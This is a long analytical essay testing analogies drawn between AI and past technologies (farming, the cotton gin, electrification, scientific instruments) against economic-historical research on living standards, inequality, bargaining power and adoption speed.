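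There are other reasons for doubt. In some regions, height held steady or even rose when farming arrived. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* tracked body size, diet and population in the central Mediterranean over 30,000 years, using height estimates for 361 people. It placed the skeletons on a continuous timescale and found trends that ran for millennia before and after the transition to farming. Researchers who compare only the periods before and after the transition could therefore attribute part of an older decline to farming. Disease marks on bones are also hard to interpret. An infection that kills a child within days leaves no trace, while someone who survives years of illness has a scarred skeleton, so a cemetery full of scarred skeletons may hold people who were better at surviving.

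These objections mostly concern how much shorter farmers became, and why. Zuckerberg's claim that people gained from each great advance needs evidence of improvement, and skeletons provide it in only a few regions. Where height did fall, recovery could be very slow. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described 6,000 years of gradual recovery after the decline.

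### Why more food did not make people richer

Farmers weren't better off than foragers, even though farming produces far more food per square kilometre. The English clergyman Thomas Malthus gave the classic explanation in 1798. When food becomes more plentiful, more children survive, and the larger population shares the same land until each person has about as much food as before.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put this into a short model. Output per worker is

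y = (A × X / L)^α

where A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land, L is the number of workers and α is a number between 0 and 1. Better technology raises y, while more workers on the same land lower it. Parents spend a fixed share of their income, γ, on raising children, and each child costs ρ. The number of surviving children per adult is therefore

n = γ × y / ρ

The population stops growing when each adult is replaced by exactly one adult (n = 1), which happens when average income, y, equals ρ/γ. Technology doesn't appear in that expression, so in the long run a better plough increases the population but leaves average income unchanged.

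Suppose α is one half and technology suddenly doubles. Income per worker rises by 41%, and each adult raises 1.41 children. The gain shrinks to 19% in the next generation, then 9%, then 4%, while the population approaches twice its original size. Real populations adjusted much more slowly, but the people who gained were still those who lived soon after the improvement.

Ashraf and Galor tested the prediction by comparing countries in the year 1500. They used the number of years since people in each territory had taken up farming as a stand-in for technology, because an earlier start gave people more time to build up inventions. Among the 31 countries with income estimates, 1% more years of farming went with 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per person, and the income effect was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. By these estimates, a country that had farmed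 for twice as long would have had about two and a half times the population density and perhaps 12% more income per person.

The income figures for 1500 are rough reconstructions by the economist Angus Maddison. If he had filled the gaps by assuming that Malthus was right, the test would be circular. Maddison denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor found that their result held in further checks.

A defender of agriculture can reply that all those extra people had lives, and that farming eventually made cities, writing and science possible. Ashraf and Galor support the second point with their finding that territories with longer histories of farming had more advanced communications and transport by the year 1000. A scribe could do things that a forager couldn't, but very few farmers became scribes. People alive today owe a great deal to the first farmers, but that doesn't mean the first farmers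 benefited.

### Grain, land and rulers

The Malthusian model treats all workers as identical, so it can't describe how farming changed the distribution of wealth. Archaeologists estimate this distribution from house sizes and summarise the differences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same amount and approaches 1 when one household has everything.

In *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, the archaeologist Timothy Kohler and his colleagues applied the method to more than 47,000 dwellings at over 1,100 sites. They found that lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after people began to grow crops. Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality's deep roots in human prehistory* (2025) puts the delay at roughly 1,500 years.

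The delay suggests that growing crops alone didn't make societies unequal. While land was plentiful, a family that wanted more food mainly needed more workers. Once population growth made good land scarce, a family that held a lot of it could become richer than others and pass the advantage on. In Eurasia, draught animals let some farmers work much larger areas. According to Washington State University's *Charting wealth inequality across millennia* (2017), this eventually created a class of landless peasants.

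The same page gives the highest modelled Gini for the ancient Old World as 0.59, compared with about 0.80 for wealth in the United States in 2000. The comparison is loose because the ancient figure is based on house sizes, which today vary much less than wealth. The trend within prehistory is more useful, since house size is the measure throughout.

Many farming societies also acquired rulers. The usual explanation is that farmers grew more than they needed, and the surplus could support kings, soldiers and priests. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that the type of crop mattered more than the size of the harvest. Wheat, barley and rice ripen in a particular season, so tax collectors know when to come. Farmers have to store the grain to eat for the rest of the year, and it keeps well in transit. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it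 and rots soon after harvest, which makes it very hard to confiscate. A society can therefore grow plenty of cassava without being able to support rulers by taxing it.

To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used a database of 1,248 societies that records how many layers of political authority stood above the local community. Rulers might have forced people to grow grain, so a correlation between cereals and hierarchy wouldn't show that cereals caused hierarchy. The researchers therefore used data on soil and climate, which rulers couldn't control, to work out where cereals would yield more calories than roots. They found that growing cereals considerably increased hierarchy, while the productivity of the land had no detectable effect. Societies that lived on roots had about as little hierarchy as societies that didn't farm.

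Most entries in that database describe societies as observers found them in the early twentieth century, long after the first states formed, so Mayshar and colleagues ran further tests on ancient cities, dated archaeological sites, and the new crops that crossed the Atlantic after 1492. These results agreed with the earlier ones, though the researchers acknowledge that no single test proves their thesis. They also can't say exactly how cereals led to states. Grain stores attract bandits as well as tax collectors, and in their model farmers are better off under a self-interested ruler who keeps the bandits away than under no ruler.

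If they are right, who ends up in charge depends less on how productive a technology is than on how easily someone can seize or withhold what it produces. In this respect, a large data centre looks more like a granary than a cassava field, because it is a valuable, fixed target that a government or an owner can control.

### Did 90% of people once farm?

Zuckerberg applies his 90% figure to about 1825 in Meta's 2025 letter and to the time before the industrial revolution in Meta's 2026 essay. Estimates of people's occupations in those periods are approximate, but good enough to test a figure that high.

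The 90% figure is wrong for Britain on either date. In the 1820s only about a quarter to a third of British workers were in agriculture. Estimates for England in 1700 mostly lie between 40% and 55%, and even those for 1500 fall well short of 90%. In the United States around 1820, the share was roughly 70% to 75%. More than nine in ten Americans lived outside towns at the time, which may be where the number comes from, but the countryside also had millers, blacksmiths, carters and shopkeepers. The claim is closest to correct for the world as a whole. Nobody counted the world's farmers in 1825, but a large majority of people in most of Asia and Africa worked on the land, so a global share of about 75% or 80% seems reasonable.

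"Growing food to survive" also poorly describes what many of these people did. Most English farm workers in the 1820s worked for wages on somebody else's land. The American figure includes hundreds of thousands of enslaved people, many of whom grew cotton or tobacco for their owners to sell.

The general point still holds after these corrections, because the share of workers in farming later fell enormously. In the United States, farming employed about half of all workers in 1880, just under 40% in 1900, about 12% in 1950 and less than 2% by 2000. Worldwide, the move off the land is far from finished, and farming still employs about a quarter of workers, or nearly 900 million people.

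### Why leaving the land raised living standards

Simple arithmetic explains most of the fall in the share of people who farm. In a country that feeds itself, the share who have to farm is the amount of food each person wants divided by the amount each farmer grows. Suppose each farmer can feed 1.11 people, so 90% of people must farm. If each farmer's output doubles and people want 20% more food, the share falls to 54%. If people want twice as much food, the share stays at 90%.

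People's appetite for food is limited, while farmers' output per hour rose. American farmers needed around 250 to 300 hours of labour to produce 100 bushels of wheat in 1830 and less than 4 hours in 1975. In Britain, farming's share of employment fell partly because the country bought grain from abroad, which moved some of the farm work to other countries.

Cheap food left families with money for other things. American households spent over 40% of their budgets on food in 1901 and about 13% a century later. They spent much of the difference on better housing, cars, medicine and entertainment, and businesses needed workers to provide these. Zuckerberg makes a similar point in Meta's 2026 essay, writing that people have "an infinite demand for new experiences". Even if he is right, that demand will create jobs only if people are needed to provide the experiences.

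In the twentieth century, people who left farming were needed elsewhere because machines could do very little of the new work. A threshing machine could beat grain out of straw, but it couldn't read a delivery note or calm an angry customer, and neither could the horses that tractors replaced. Many farm children first had to learn the necessary skills, and the public paid for much of the teaching. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 9% in 1910 to about half by 1940.

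The competition for workers also helped some of those who stayed on the farms. When the agricultural writer James Caird toured England in 1850 and 1851, he found that farm labourers in the northern counties earned about 37% more than those in the south. He put this down to the nearby mines and factories. Northern labourers had more bargaining power because they could go to work there if a farmer paid too little.

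### The cotton gin

The cotton gin is a much harder case for the view that saving labour frees the labourer. The type of cotton that grew well across most of the American South has sticky seeds. Removing them by hand was tedious, and one person could clean about a pound of cotton a day. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine let a worker clean about fifty.

The work of cleaning cotton had limited production. Once cleaning became cheap, planters could profit from growing as much as they could get other people to plant and pick, and British textile mills bought nearly all they could supply. Demand for cheap cloth, unlike demand for food, was far from its limit. The American crop rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860. Over the same period the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 to nearly four million, and owners and traders forced roughly a million people to move from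 the older slave states towards the new cotton lands.

The cotton gin was only one cause of slavery's expansion. Slavery also expanded in Cuba and Brazil, where planters grew sugar and coffee and didn't need a gin. In the United States, the government drove Native American nations off the land that planters wanted, and the law protected slaveholders' property. Historians disagree about whether American slavery would have faded without the gin. But the gin clearly made slavery more profitable, at a time when several northern states were starting to abolish it.

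Being needed did not protect enslaved workers. No machine could match people at picking cotton until the 1940s, and demand for the work soared. But the rise in its value went to the owners, and by 1860 a young man sold for around $1,800 in New Orleans. Millions of people in Britain and elsewhere got cheap, washable clothes. If we counted everyone whose living standards the cotton gin affected, we might well find more winners than losers, which is a good reason not to judge a technology by that count alone.

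When a machine makes workers' remaining tasks more valuable, they gain bargaining power only if they are free to refuse the work and look for something better. Most workers who use AI today are free to quit, so the history of the cotton gin doesn't predict their future. But it shows that a prediction of continued demand for human work can be correct without establishing who will be paid for that work.

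### Counting in generations

At 25 years to a generation, about 470 generations passed between the start of farming and a large, lasting rise in average income. In parts of Europe, height took about 240 generations to recover. Farming eventually led to writing and cities, which added to what people could do, but for most of that time only a small minority could use them. Families without land probably lost bargaining power once land became scarce, which happened about 60 generations after farming began, according to the Washington State estimate. Farmers had less political say where states that taxed grain replaced small communities, and most could not vote until the nineteenth or twentieth century.

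The move off the land did far more for the people involved. The share of Americans who farmed fell from about three quarters to under 2% in about eight generations, while living standards rose greatly and people could do a much wider range of things. Those who could leave for other work gained bargaining power. But enslaved people were not emancipated until about three generations after the cotton gin, and many then worked as sharecroppers whose debts made it hard to leave.

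When people who farmed gained a political say depended much more on laws and political struggles than on crop yields. Many English farm labourers gained the vote in 1884, long after most people in the country had left farming. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War, lost it again in most places by the early 1900s, and recovered it in practice only in the 1960s.

Eight generations is quick by the standards of the first farmers, but it was long enough for much of the change to happen between parents and children. A farmer could keep farming while his daughter went to high school and became a typist. The number of Americans working on farms didn't start to fall until the 1910s, even though their share of the workforce had been falling for a century. If AI took over office work within ten or fifteen years, office workers themselves would have to find other work.

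## How did electricity come to benefit ordinary people?

Electricity reached most Americans within a lifetime. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and by 1930 about 85% of American homes outside farms had it. But a factory hand who started work in 1882 would have been close to retirement before electricity did much to raise factory output, and a farmer of the same age would probably have died before getting it. Anyone who uses electricity as a guide to AI has to explain why the benefits took so long to reach factories and farms, and what eventually brought them there.

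### Motors in old factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and when a shaft broke, a whole room had to stop.

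The first manufacturers to buy large electric motors mostly put them where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. This saved little money, because fuel or purchased current made up only 0.5% to 3% of the total cost of manufacturing. Some factories split their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25% but total costs by less than 1%.

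The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order in which the work passed between them. Without shafts and belts overhead, there was room for cranes and better lighting, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His examples came from enthusiasts who had adopted electricity early, so they probably flatter it, but the national figures later moved in the same direction:

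| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1899 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, but output per hour had risen by only 28% over the previous twenty years. It rose by 72% over the next ten years. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) measures output against labour and capital together. By that measure, manufacturing productivity had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

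In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) joked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He was adapting the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers, whose effect on productivity had also disappointed economists up to then. David thought the history of electricity helped explain the disappointment, but he warned against taking the comparison literally.

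Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching to unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. They had already paid for their shafts, and few would scrap a sound building to save a little coal. Most machine tools came with pulleys for belts and had nowhere to mount a motor. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for motors. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, and until then many factories generated their own. Unit drive spread largely through new plants, many of them built during the boom of the 1920s, while one shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

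### Why factory pay rose

Between 1919 and 1929, American factories raised their output by 64% with about 5% fewer hours of work. Needing less labor could easily have weakened workers' bargaining power, and in some jobs, such as connecting telephone calls, electrical equipment eventually replaced people. But according to David and Wright, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to general prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade before.

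They trace the rise in pay mostly to a fall in immigration. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year arrived in the United States. The First World War interrupted this, and Congress then passed laws that kept most European immigrants out, so employers had to compete for the workers already there. The timing fits this explanation, since much of the rise in pay came before the big rise in productivity.

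David and Wright attribute some of the rise in pay to electricity, because stoppages were expensive in a fast-moving electrified plant and reliable workers who stayed were therefore worth more to an employer. But they treat electrification and the fall in immigration as largely independent. If another million workers had arrived each year, pay would probably have risen more slowly, even with the same motors. The 1920s are therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose technology gives workers bargaining power when nothing else makes them scarce.

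### Why farms had to wait

In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light. Power lines spread through towns and cities over the next three decades, but fewer than 10% of farm households had electricity by 1930 (Lewis and Severnini, 2017, *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*).

Electricity companies had calculated that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only about three in the country. If a mile cost $2,000 in both places, the line would cost $10 to $40 per city customer and about $670 per farm. In one trial supervised by the industry's trade association, new lines to 359 families lost $8,000 on a $94,000 investment. A smaller trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, gave some reason to doubt the companies' pessimism about rural service. Its eight farms used 50% more electricity than planners had predicted, but they had free use of appliances and machinery,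 which few farmers could expect.

In May 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for rural power lines. It offered 25-year loans at about 3% interest, when most such loans cost 6%. Many private companies didn't apply because they thought the low electricity rates the REA required would make the lines unprofitable. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) reports that about 90% of the money went to non-profit cooperatives owned by their customers.

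Some private companies tried to stop the cooperatives from forming. They sent representatives to farmers' meetings to ask alarming questions about what members would owe if the cooperative failed, though a member risked only a $5 fee. Many states also lacked the legal form that cooperatives needed, so the REA wrote a model law, which 23 states had passed by 1940. REA engineers cut the cost of a mile of line to $850, partly by doubling the distance between poles.

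A typical cooperative borrowed $230,000, built 250 miles of line and connected about 800 customers. By 1940 there were as many as 600 cooperatives, according to *Meet Mr. Kilowatt* in Technology's Stories. Their lines had brought power to more than 956,000 farms, more than all suppliers had connected in the 53 years before the REA. By 1950 over 90% of American farms had electricity. Taxpayers lost little, since nearly all the borrowers repaid.

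Private companies roughly tripled the share of farms with electricity between 1925 and 1930, so they might have reached most farms eventually, though the Depression makes it hard to guess when. The Rural Electrification Administration didn't reach everyone quickly either. It favoured places near existing lines, where cooperatives could get cheap power and were more likely to repay their loans.

Families also benefit little from a nearby power line if they can't afford to use electricity. Other federal programs of the 1930s helped American households borrow for wiring and appliances. In rural Rwanda, Masselus et al. (2024) followed 41 communities that the grid had reached up to ten years earlier. Almost half of the households still had no connection, and electricity use was low and hadn't grown. Lewis and Severnini suggest that limited credit may help explain why rural electrification has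 produced smaller benefits in poorer countries.

### What farm families gained

Places that get electricity early are often already richer or growing faster, so simply comparing them with other places would exaggerate electricity's effects. To avoid this, Lewis and Severnini used the openings of more than 600 large power plants in the United States between 1930 and 1960. Companies chose the sites mainly based on costs and demand in the cities, so rural counties near a new plant tended to get electricity sooner for reasons that had little to do with their own prospects.

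In these counties, farms produced more, the farm population shrank more slowly, and land and houses became more valuable. Local incomes didn't rise noticeably. Lewis and Severnini estimate from the property values that electricity was worth 24% of annual income to the typical farm. About 60% of the benefit came from better living conditions in the home and the rest from the farm's work.

The 24% figure may be too high. It amounts to $2,400 a year, while a small diesel generator cost at most $5,200 to buy and about $500 a year to run. A family that valued electricity that much could have recovered the purchase price in under three years, yet fewer than 4% of farms owned a generator in 1930. Many families couldn't borrow the money, and a small generator supplied much less electricity than a power line, which may partly explain why so few farms had one.

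The rise in property values also shows that landowners received part of the benefit. About four in ten American farmers were tenants in the 1930s, and house rents rose along with house prices, so a tenant who got electric light could also end up paying more rent.

Kitchens and Fishback compared counties that received different amounts in REA loans. The average loan was associated with about 5% more output per farm by 1939 than the county would otherwise have had. It also accounted for about 13% of the fall in infant mortality in those counties during the 1930s. Outside farming, the effects were mostly small.

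The long-run effects on local economies were larger. By 2000, counties that had gained early access to electricity had 15% more people than similar counties that got it later, and Lewis and Severnini found that property values and incomes had grown more too. Some of that growth probably shifted from one county to another, so we can't count all of it as a gain for the country.

Farm families clearly gained in living standards and in what they could do, but there is much less evidence that their pay rose. Members of cooperatives also gained a vote on how their supplier was run, a small kind of political say, but that vote came from owning the company.

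### Regulating the electricity companies

City customers usually had only one electricity company to buy from. Two sets of wires along the same street would have cost about twice as much and served the same houses. A single supplier could overcharge, so from 1907, beginning with New York and Wisconsin, most states gave commissions the power to control prices. A commission worked out how much a company could collect each year with a formula such as

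allowed revenue = running costs + (permitted rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose a company has running costs of $10 million, $50 million invested and a permitted return of 7% on that investment. It may collect $13.5 million, so if it sells 270 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. In return for protected territories, companies had to serve the customers in them on published terms.

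Regulated companies' prices fell substantially in real terms after about 1914. David and Wright attribute this partly to political changes that freed the companies from town governments and let them build large regional networks. It is less clear that the commissions themselves brought prices down. In a 1962 paper, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared states with and without commissions and found hardly any difference in electricity prices. Larger and more efficient power stations were cutting costs in both groups of states.

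State commissions also struggled to regulate holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. By the early 1930s, eight holding-company groups controlled nearly three quarters of the private electricity business. This took little money. Suppose that voting shares make up a fifth of each company's funding and that half the votes are enough for control. An investor then needs $10 million to control a $100 million power company. If a second company with the same structure holds that $10 million stake, the investor needs only $1 million to control both. Adding a third such company to hold the $1 million stake reduces the sum to $100,000.

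The company at the top could charge the power companies below it high fees for management and engineering, which they passed on to customers as operating costs. A state commission had little power over a parent company in another state. In 1932 the group built by Samuel Insull of Chicago collapsed, and many small investors lost their savings.

Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which broke up most of the groups. Each group could generally keep only one connected system, and the Act limited the layers of ownership above it. The companies fought the Act in court for years, and the break-up lasted into the 1950s. They had a reasonable argument, since holding companies had raised much of the money for the regional networks that made power cheap. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

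### Did appliances save women time?

Women did most of the housework that electricity made easier. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) estimated that a family of five with pumped water could save over 300 hours and 350 miles of walking a year, and a washing machine saved about nine hours a week. But in 1976 the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan observed that household technology had removed much of the drudgery of housework without reducing the hours spent on it. Families had begun to expect cleaner clothes, cleaner houses and more varied meals. Middle-class women also took over work that servants and laundresses used to do, while men and children had done some of the chores that disappeared, such as chopping wood.

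Later studies of how people spent their time partly support her. The economist Valerie Ramey found that total time spent on work in the home stayed roughly constant from 1920 to 1960, though women's share of it fell. Ramey estimates that women of working age did about six hours less of this work a week in 1965 than in 1900, and about twelve hours less in 2005 than in 1965, while men did more.

The hours that appliances saved were useful even when women spent them on other work at home. Lewis and Severnini cite research by Lewis that found children's health improved as a result. Some women used the time to earn money. The economist Taryn Dinkelman found that women's employment rose by about nine percentage points in rural South African communities that gained electricity.

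Appliances made housework less exhausting well before they made most women's working hours much shorter. AI may affect office workers similarly, since someone who can draft a report in a tenth of the time may soon have to produce ten reports.

### Checking OpenAI's rural town

Altman and Pachocki set their story about power lines in a rural American town in the 1920s. The date is plausible for a town, because almost every major town had electricity by 1930. But a family on a farm a few miles away might well have hauled water and washed clothes by hand for another ten or twenty years. Many such families got electricity because the government lent money to cooperatives that some electricity companies had tried to block.

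Their figure of 23 years for the rise in lifespan is about right if they counted from 1920, when American life expectancy at birth was about 54. By 2000 it was about 77. They credit the rise largely to healthcare, sanitation and living standards, and say that electrification and related progress "enabled or accelerated" many of the advances. Kitchens and Fishback's estimate supports a more modest version of this claim. It attributes to rural power lines about an eighth of one decade's fall in infant mortality in the counties that got the loans. Electricity also helped indirectly, by running water pumps and laboratories, but nobody could calculate its total contribution from the 23-year rise alone.

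The essay's figure of 50% for income growth is far too low. Based on Devine's data for real national output, output per person more than tripled between 1920 and 1980. By 2000, average income was about five times its 1920 level, an increase of roughly 400%.

### Does the same history predict slow change?

Many people besides optimists about superintelligence compare AI to electricity. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, called the comparison standard among social scientists, policymakers and AI experts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a very different lesson from the comparison than the optimists do. They expect AI's great economic and social effects to take decades.

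Narayanan and Kapoor describe three stages in the spread of AI. Researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, and people and firms decide to use the products. Each stage has its own pace, so rapid progress in the laboratory doesn't guarantee rapid change in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI without drastic new policies, and they expect problems like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Their forecast is therefore about a world without superintelligence, and we can't use it to predict how quickly such a system would spread if someone built one.

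Electricity was slow to reach ordinary people, which is awkward for Altman's prediction that people will expect AI everywhere within ten years. Anyone who expects AI to bring the same benefits because it resembles electricity needs a reason not to expect the same delays.

AI has reached individuals faster than electricity did. In September 2026, OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, less than four years after its launch. That is roughly one person in seven worldwide. Seventeen years after Edison began to sell power, 3% of American homes had electric light. But ChatGPT's users already had phones and internet connections, while Edison's customers had to wait for someone to lay cables and wire their houses.

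Firms have adopted AI more slowly. A US Census Bureau survey in July 2026 found that 22% of American firms were using it. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 25% of factory power that electric motors supplied in 1909, which measures how much of the work electricity did. A firm can count as using AI if one employee drafts emails with it. If AI were measured by how much of the work it does, its share would probably be well below 22%.

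The history of factories suggests that organisations can gain access to a technology faster than they can reorganise around it. An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot is like the mill in Taftville that attached a motor to its old shafts. The equivalent of unit drive would be to redesign the whole process, so that an AI system checks and pays routine claims while people handle disputes and suspected fraud. That takes longer because the insurer must change jobs, databases and contracts, and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

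Some causes of the old delay are weaker today. Offices have no line shafts, and a firm can replace software without rebuilding its premises. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did with motors, and take customers from firms that can't adapt. Unlike a motor, AI may also help to plan the reorganisation. These are good reasons to expect a faster change than the roughly forty years that factories needed, though legal duties and the need for trust could still slow it in fields such as medicine.

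The ChatGPT figure is strong evidence against the view that AI will reach people as slowly as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about what happens after AI reaches people, and the number of users doesn't test it. A better test would be whether output per hour grows faster at firms that have rebuilt their work around AI than at other firms, and how soon.

Slow reorganisation can also prolong differences between countries. Ding and Dafoe calculate that Russia didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. They argue that countries which start behind with a general-purpose technology don't necessarily catch up, because they also need the engineers and industries to use it well.

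### Intelligence on a meter

At an infrastructure summit in Washington on 11 March 2026, Altman said he foresaw a future in which intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter", as Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) reported. Customers would pay for the tokens they use. He warned that a shortage of compute could limit access or raise prices, and he later repeated the warning in Chapel Hill.

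Altman also cited the old promise that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", which suggests that he wants intelligence to be abundant. The critics described in Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* worried more about what would happen if a handful of companies controlled access to advanced reasoning, and if schools and governments came to depend on them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* that Altman acknowledged at the same summit that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital, and said that nobody knew what to do about it. Cheap metered intelligence would raise living standards, but it wouldn't restore that balance.

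In the American sense, an electricity company was a public utility because a commission checked its prices and it had a duty to serve, not because it metered what customers used. Altman mentioned neither the commission nor the duty in his remark. OpenAI can change its prices or withdraw a product without asking a public utility commission.

There is a reasonable case for leaving AI prices unregulated. Several companies sell AI, and customers can switch between them without new wires, so competition may keep prices down. The formula used to set electricity prices would also suit AI badly, because it would guarantee a return on expensive data centres even after better chips had made them obsolete. A commission would also find the quality of an answer much harder to measure than a kilowatt-hour, which is the same from any supplier.

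Customers have more reason to want protection from an AI company than from an electricity company. An AI company processes its customers' questions and shapes the answers, whereas an electricity company learns very little about what people do with its power and can't use their lamps to promote a political party. Even if intelligence becomes very cheap, people could end up dependent on a supplier that knows their plans and influences their decisions.

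Farmers' cooperatives found a way to bargain with large power suppliers. Power was by far their biggest expense, and a fraction of a cent in the wholesale price could decide whether a project was financially sound. If a cooperative couldn't buy power at about one cent per kilowatt-hour, the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) could lend it the money to build its own generating station. The REA seldom did so, with only about 3.7% of its loans going to such stations, but the possibility presumably helped in negotiations. A town or trade union that wanted to buy AI for its members would need a similar alternative, such as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It could then refuse a bad price, as long as the open-weight model was nearly as good as the supplier's.

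## Is advanced AI a scientific instrument, or does it take the scientist's place?

People who build AI for research tend to compare it with the telescope or the microscope rather than with electricity. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has called AI "the microscope of the future", according to AIM Research's *DeepMind Says AI Is the Microscope of the Future*. The comparison is flattering because biologists used microscopes to discover bacteria, billions of people live longer as a result, and microscopes did not replace biologists. If superintelligence were a similar instrument, scientists should make more discoveries and remain in charge of them.

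Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the body, and a laboratory could take years to work out just one. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures, and DeepMind then used it to predict about 200 million. People picked the problem, supplied the examples and compared the predictions with measured structures, much as they would test a new microscope.

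In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis said people should think of AI as a tool "for the next decade or so". He expects human experts to supply the hypotheses during that time and AI to make those experts ten or a hundred times more efficient. After that, he said, AI systems may become more like collaborators.

His colleague Pushmeet Kohli prefers to compare AI to the telescope. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) calls AI the latest in a line of instruments and ends by observing that the telescope "didn't make astronomers obsolete". But he also writes that we are moving towards AI that "begins to do science". Telescopes don't do astronomy themselves, so the comparison gives no reassurance about the systems he expects next.

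Zuckerberg makes a related claim in Meta's August essay: "Invention, not automation, will be the greatest contribution of superintelligence." He argues that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, while superintelligence could invent an unlimited number of useful things for that person. But invention and automation overlap, because inventing is also work that people do. If a superintelligence designs a drug on its own, it has automated a chemist's job. Many inventions also automate something, as the cotton gin did.

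### What an instrument does

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys described scientific instruments as extensions of human abilities. An optical telescope extends the sight people already have, a sonar screen turns echoes into a picture, and other instruments detect things people can't sense at all, such as magnetic fields. Humphreys argued that computers similarly extend our ability to calculate, since they can solve equations that nobody could work through by hand.

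A person still decides where to point the instrument and how to interpret the result. In January 1610 Galileo saw a few points of light beside Jupiter through his telescope. He chose to look again on the following nights, noticed that the points had moved, and worked out that they were moons.

In a 2009 paper, Humphreys distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which people and machines do science together, from an automated one, in which machines do all of it. In the hybrid scenario, somebody has to understand what the machines produce, so scientists must fit the machines' methods to human limits. That need disappears in the automated scenario.

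We can divide research into five steps: choosing a question, proposing an answer, designing a test, carrying out the test and judging the result. A microscope helps mainly with carrying out the test. To see whether AI is a comparable instrument, we can look at which of these steps it has begun to do.

### Inventing a way to invent

The best economic argument for research AI comes from a 1957 study of hybrid corn by the economist Zvi Griliches, who described it as "the invention of a method of inventing". Breeders had learned to cross inbred lines to get seed with higher yields. A hybrid that grew well in Iowa might fail in Alabama, but breeders could use the same method to produce one for Alabama. Griliches later estimated that, as of 1955, the average dollar invested in hybrid-corn research was returning at least $7 a year.

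A small calculation shows why such methods matter. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. An ordinary invention adds 5% once, while a new method of inventing raises the yearly improvement to 1.5%. After ten years, technology is about 16% better in either case. After thirty years, it is 42% better with the ordinary invention and 56% better with the new method. The gap continues to widen as long as the method keeps working.

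Kohli calls AI "an invention for invention" and offers GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new materials, as an example. It proposed 2.2 million crystals and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Kohli's team equated this to 800 years of scientific progress, but laboratories still have to make and test the promising crystals before any can be used in, say, a battery. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a selection of the proposals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

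A bolder version of the argument depends on how fast AI research effort is growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the number of AI systems of a given ability that each unit of computing power can run grows about tenfold a year. The computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the combined growth is about 25-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI contributed as much research as people do and these trends continued, total effort would rise about thirteenfold in the following year. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

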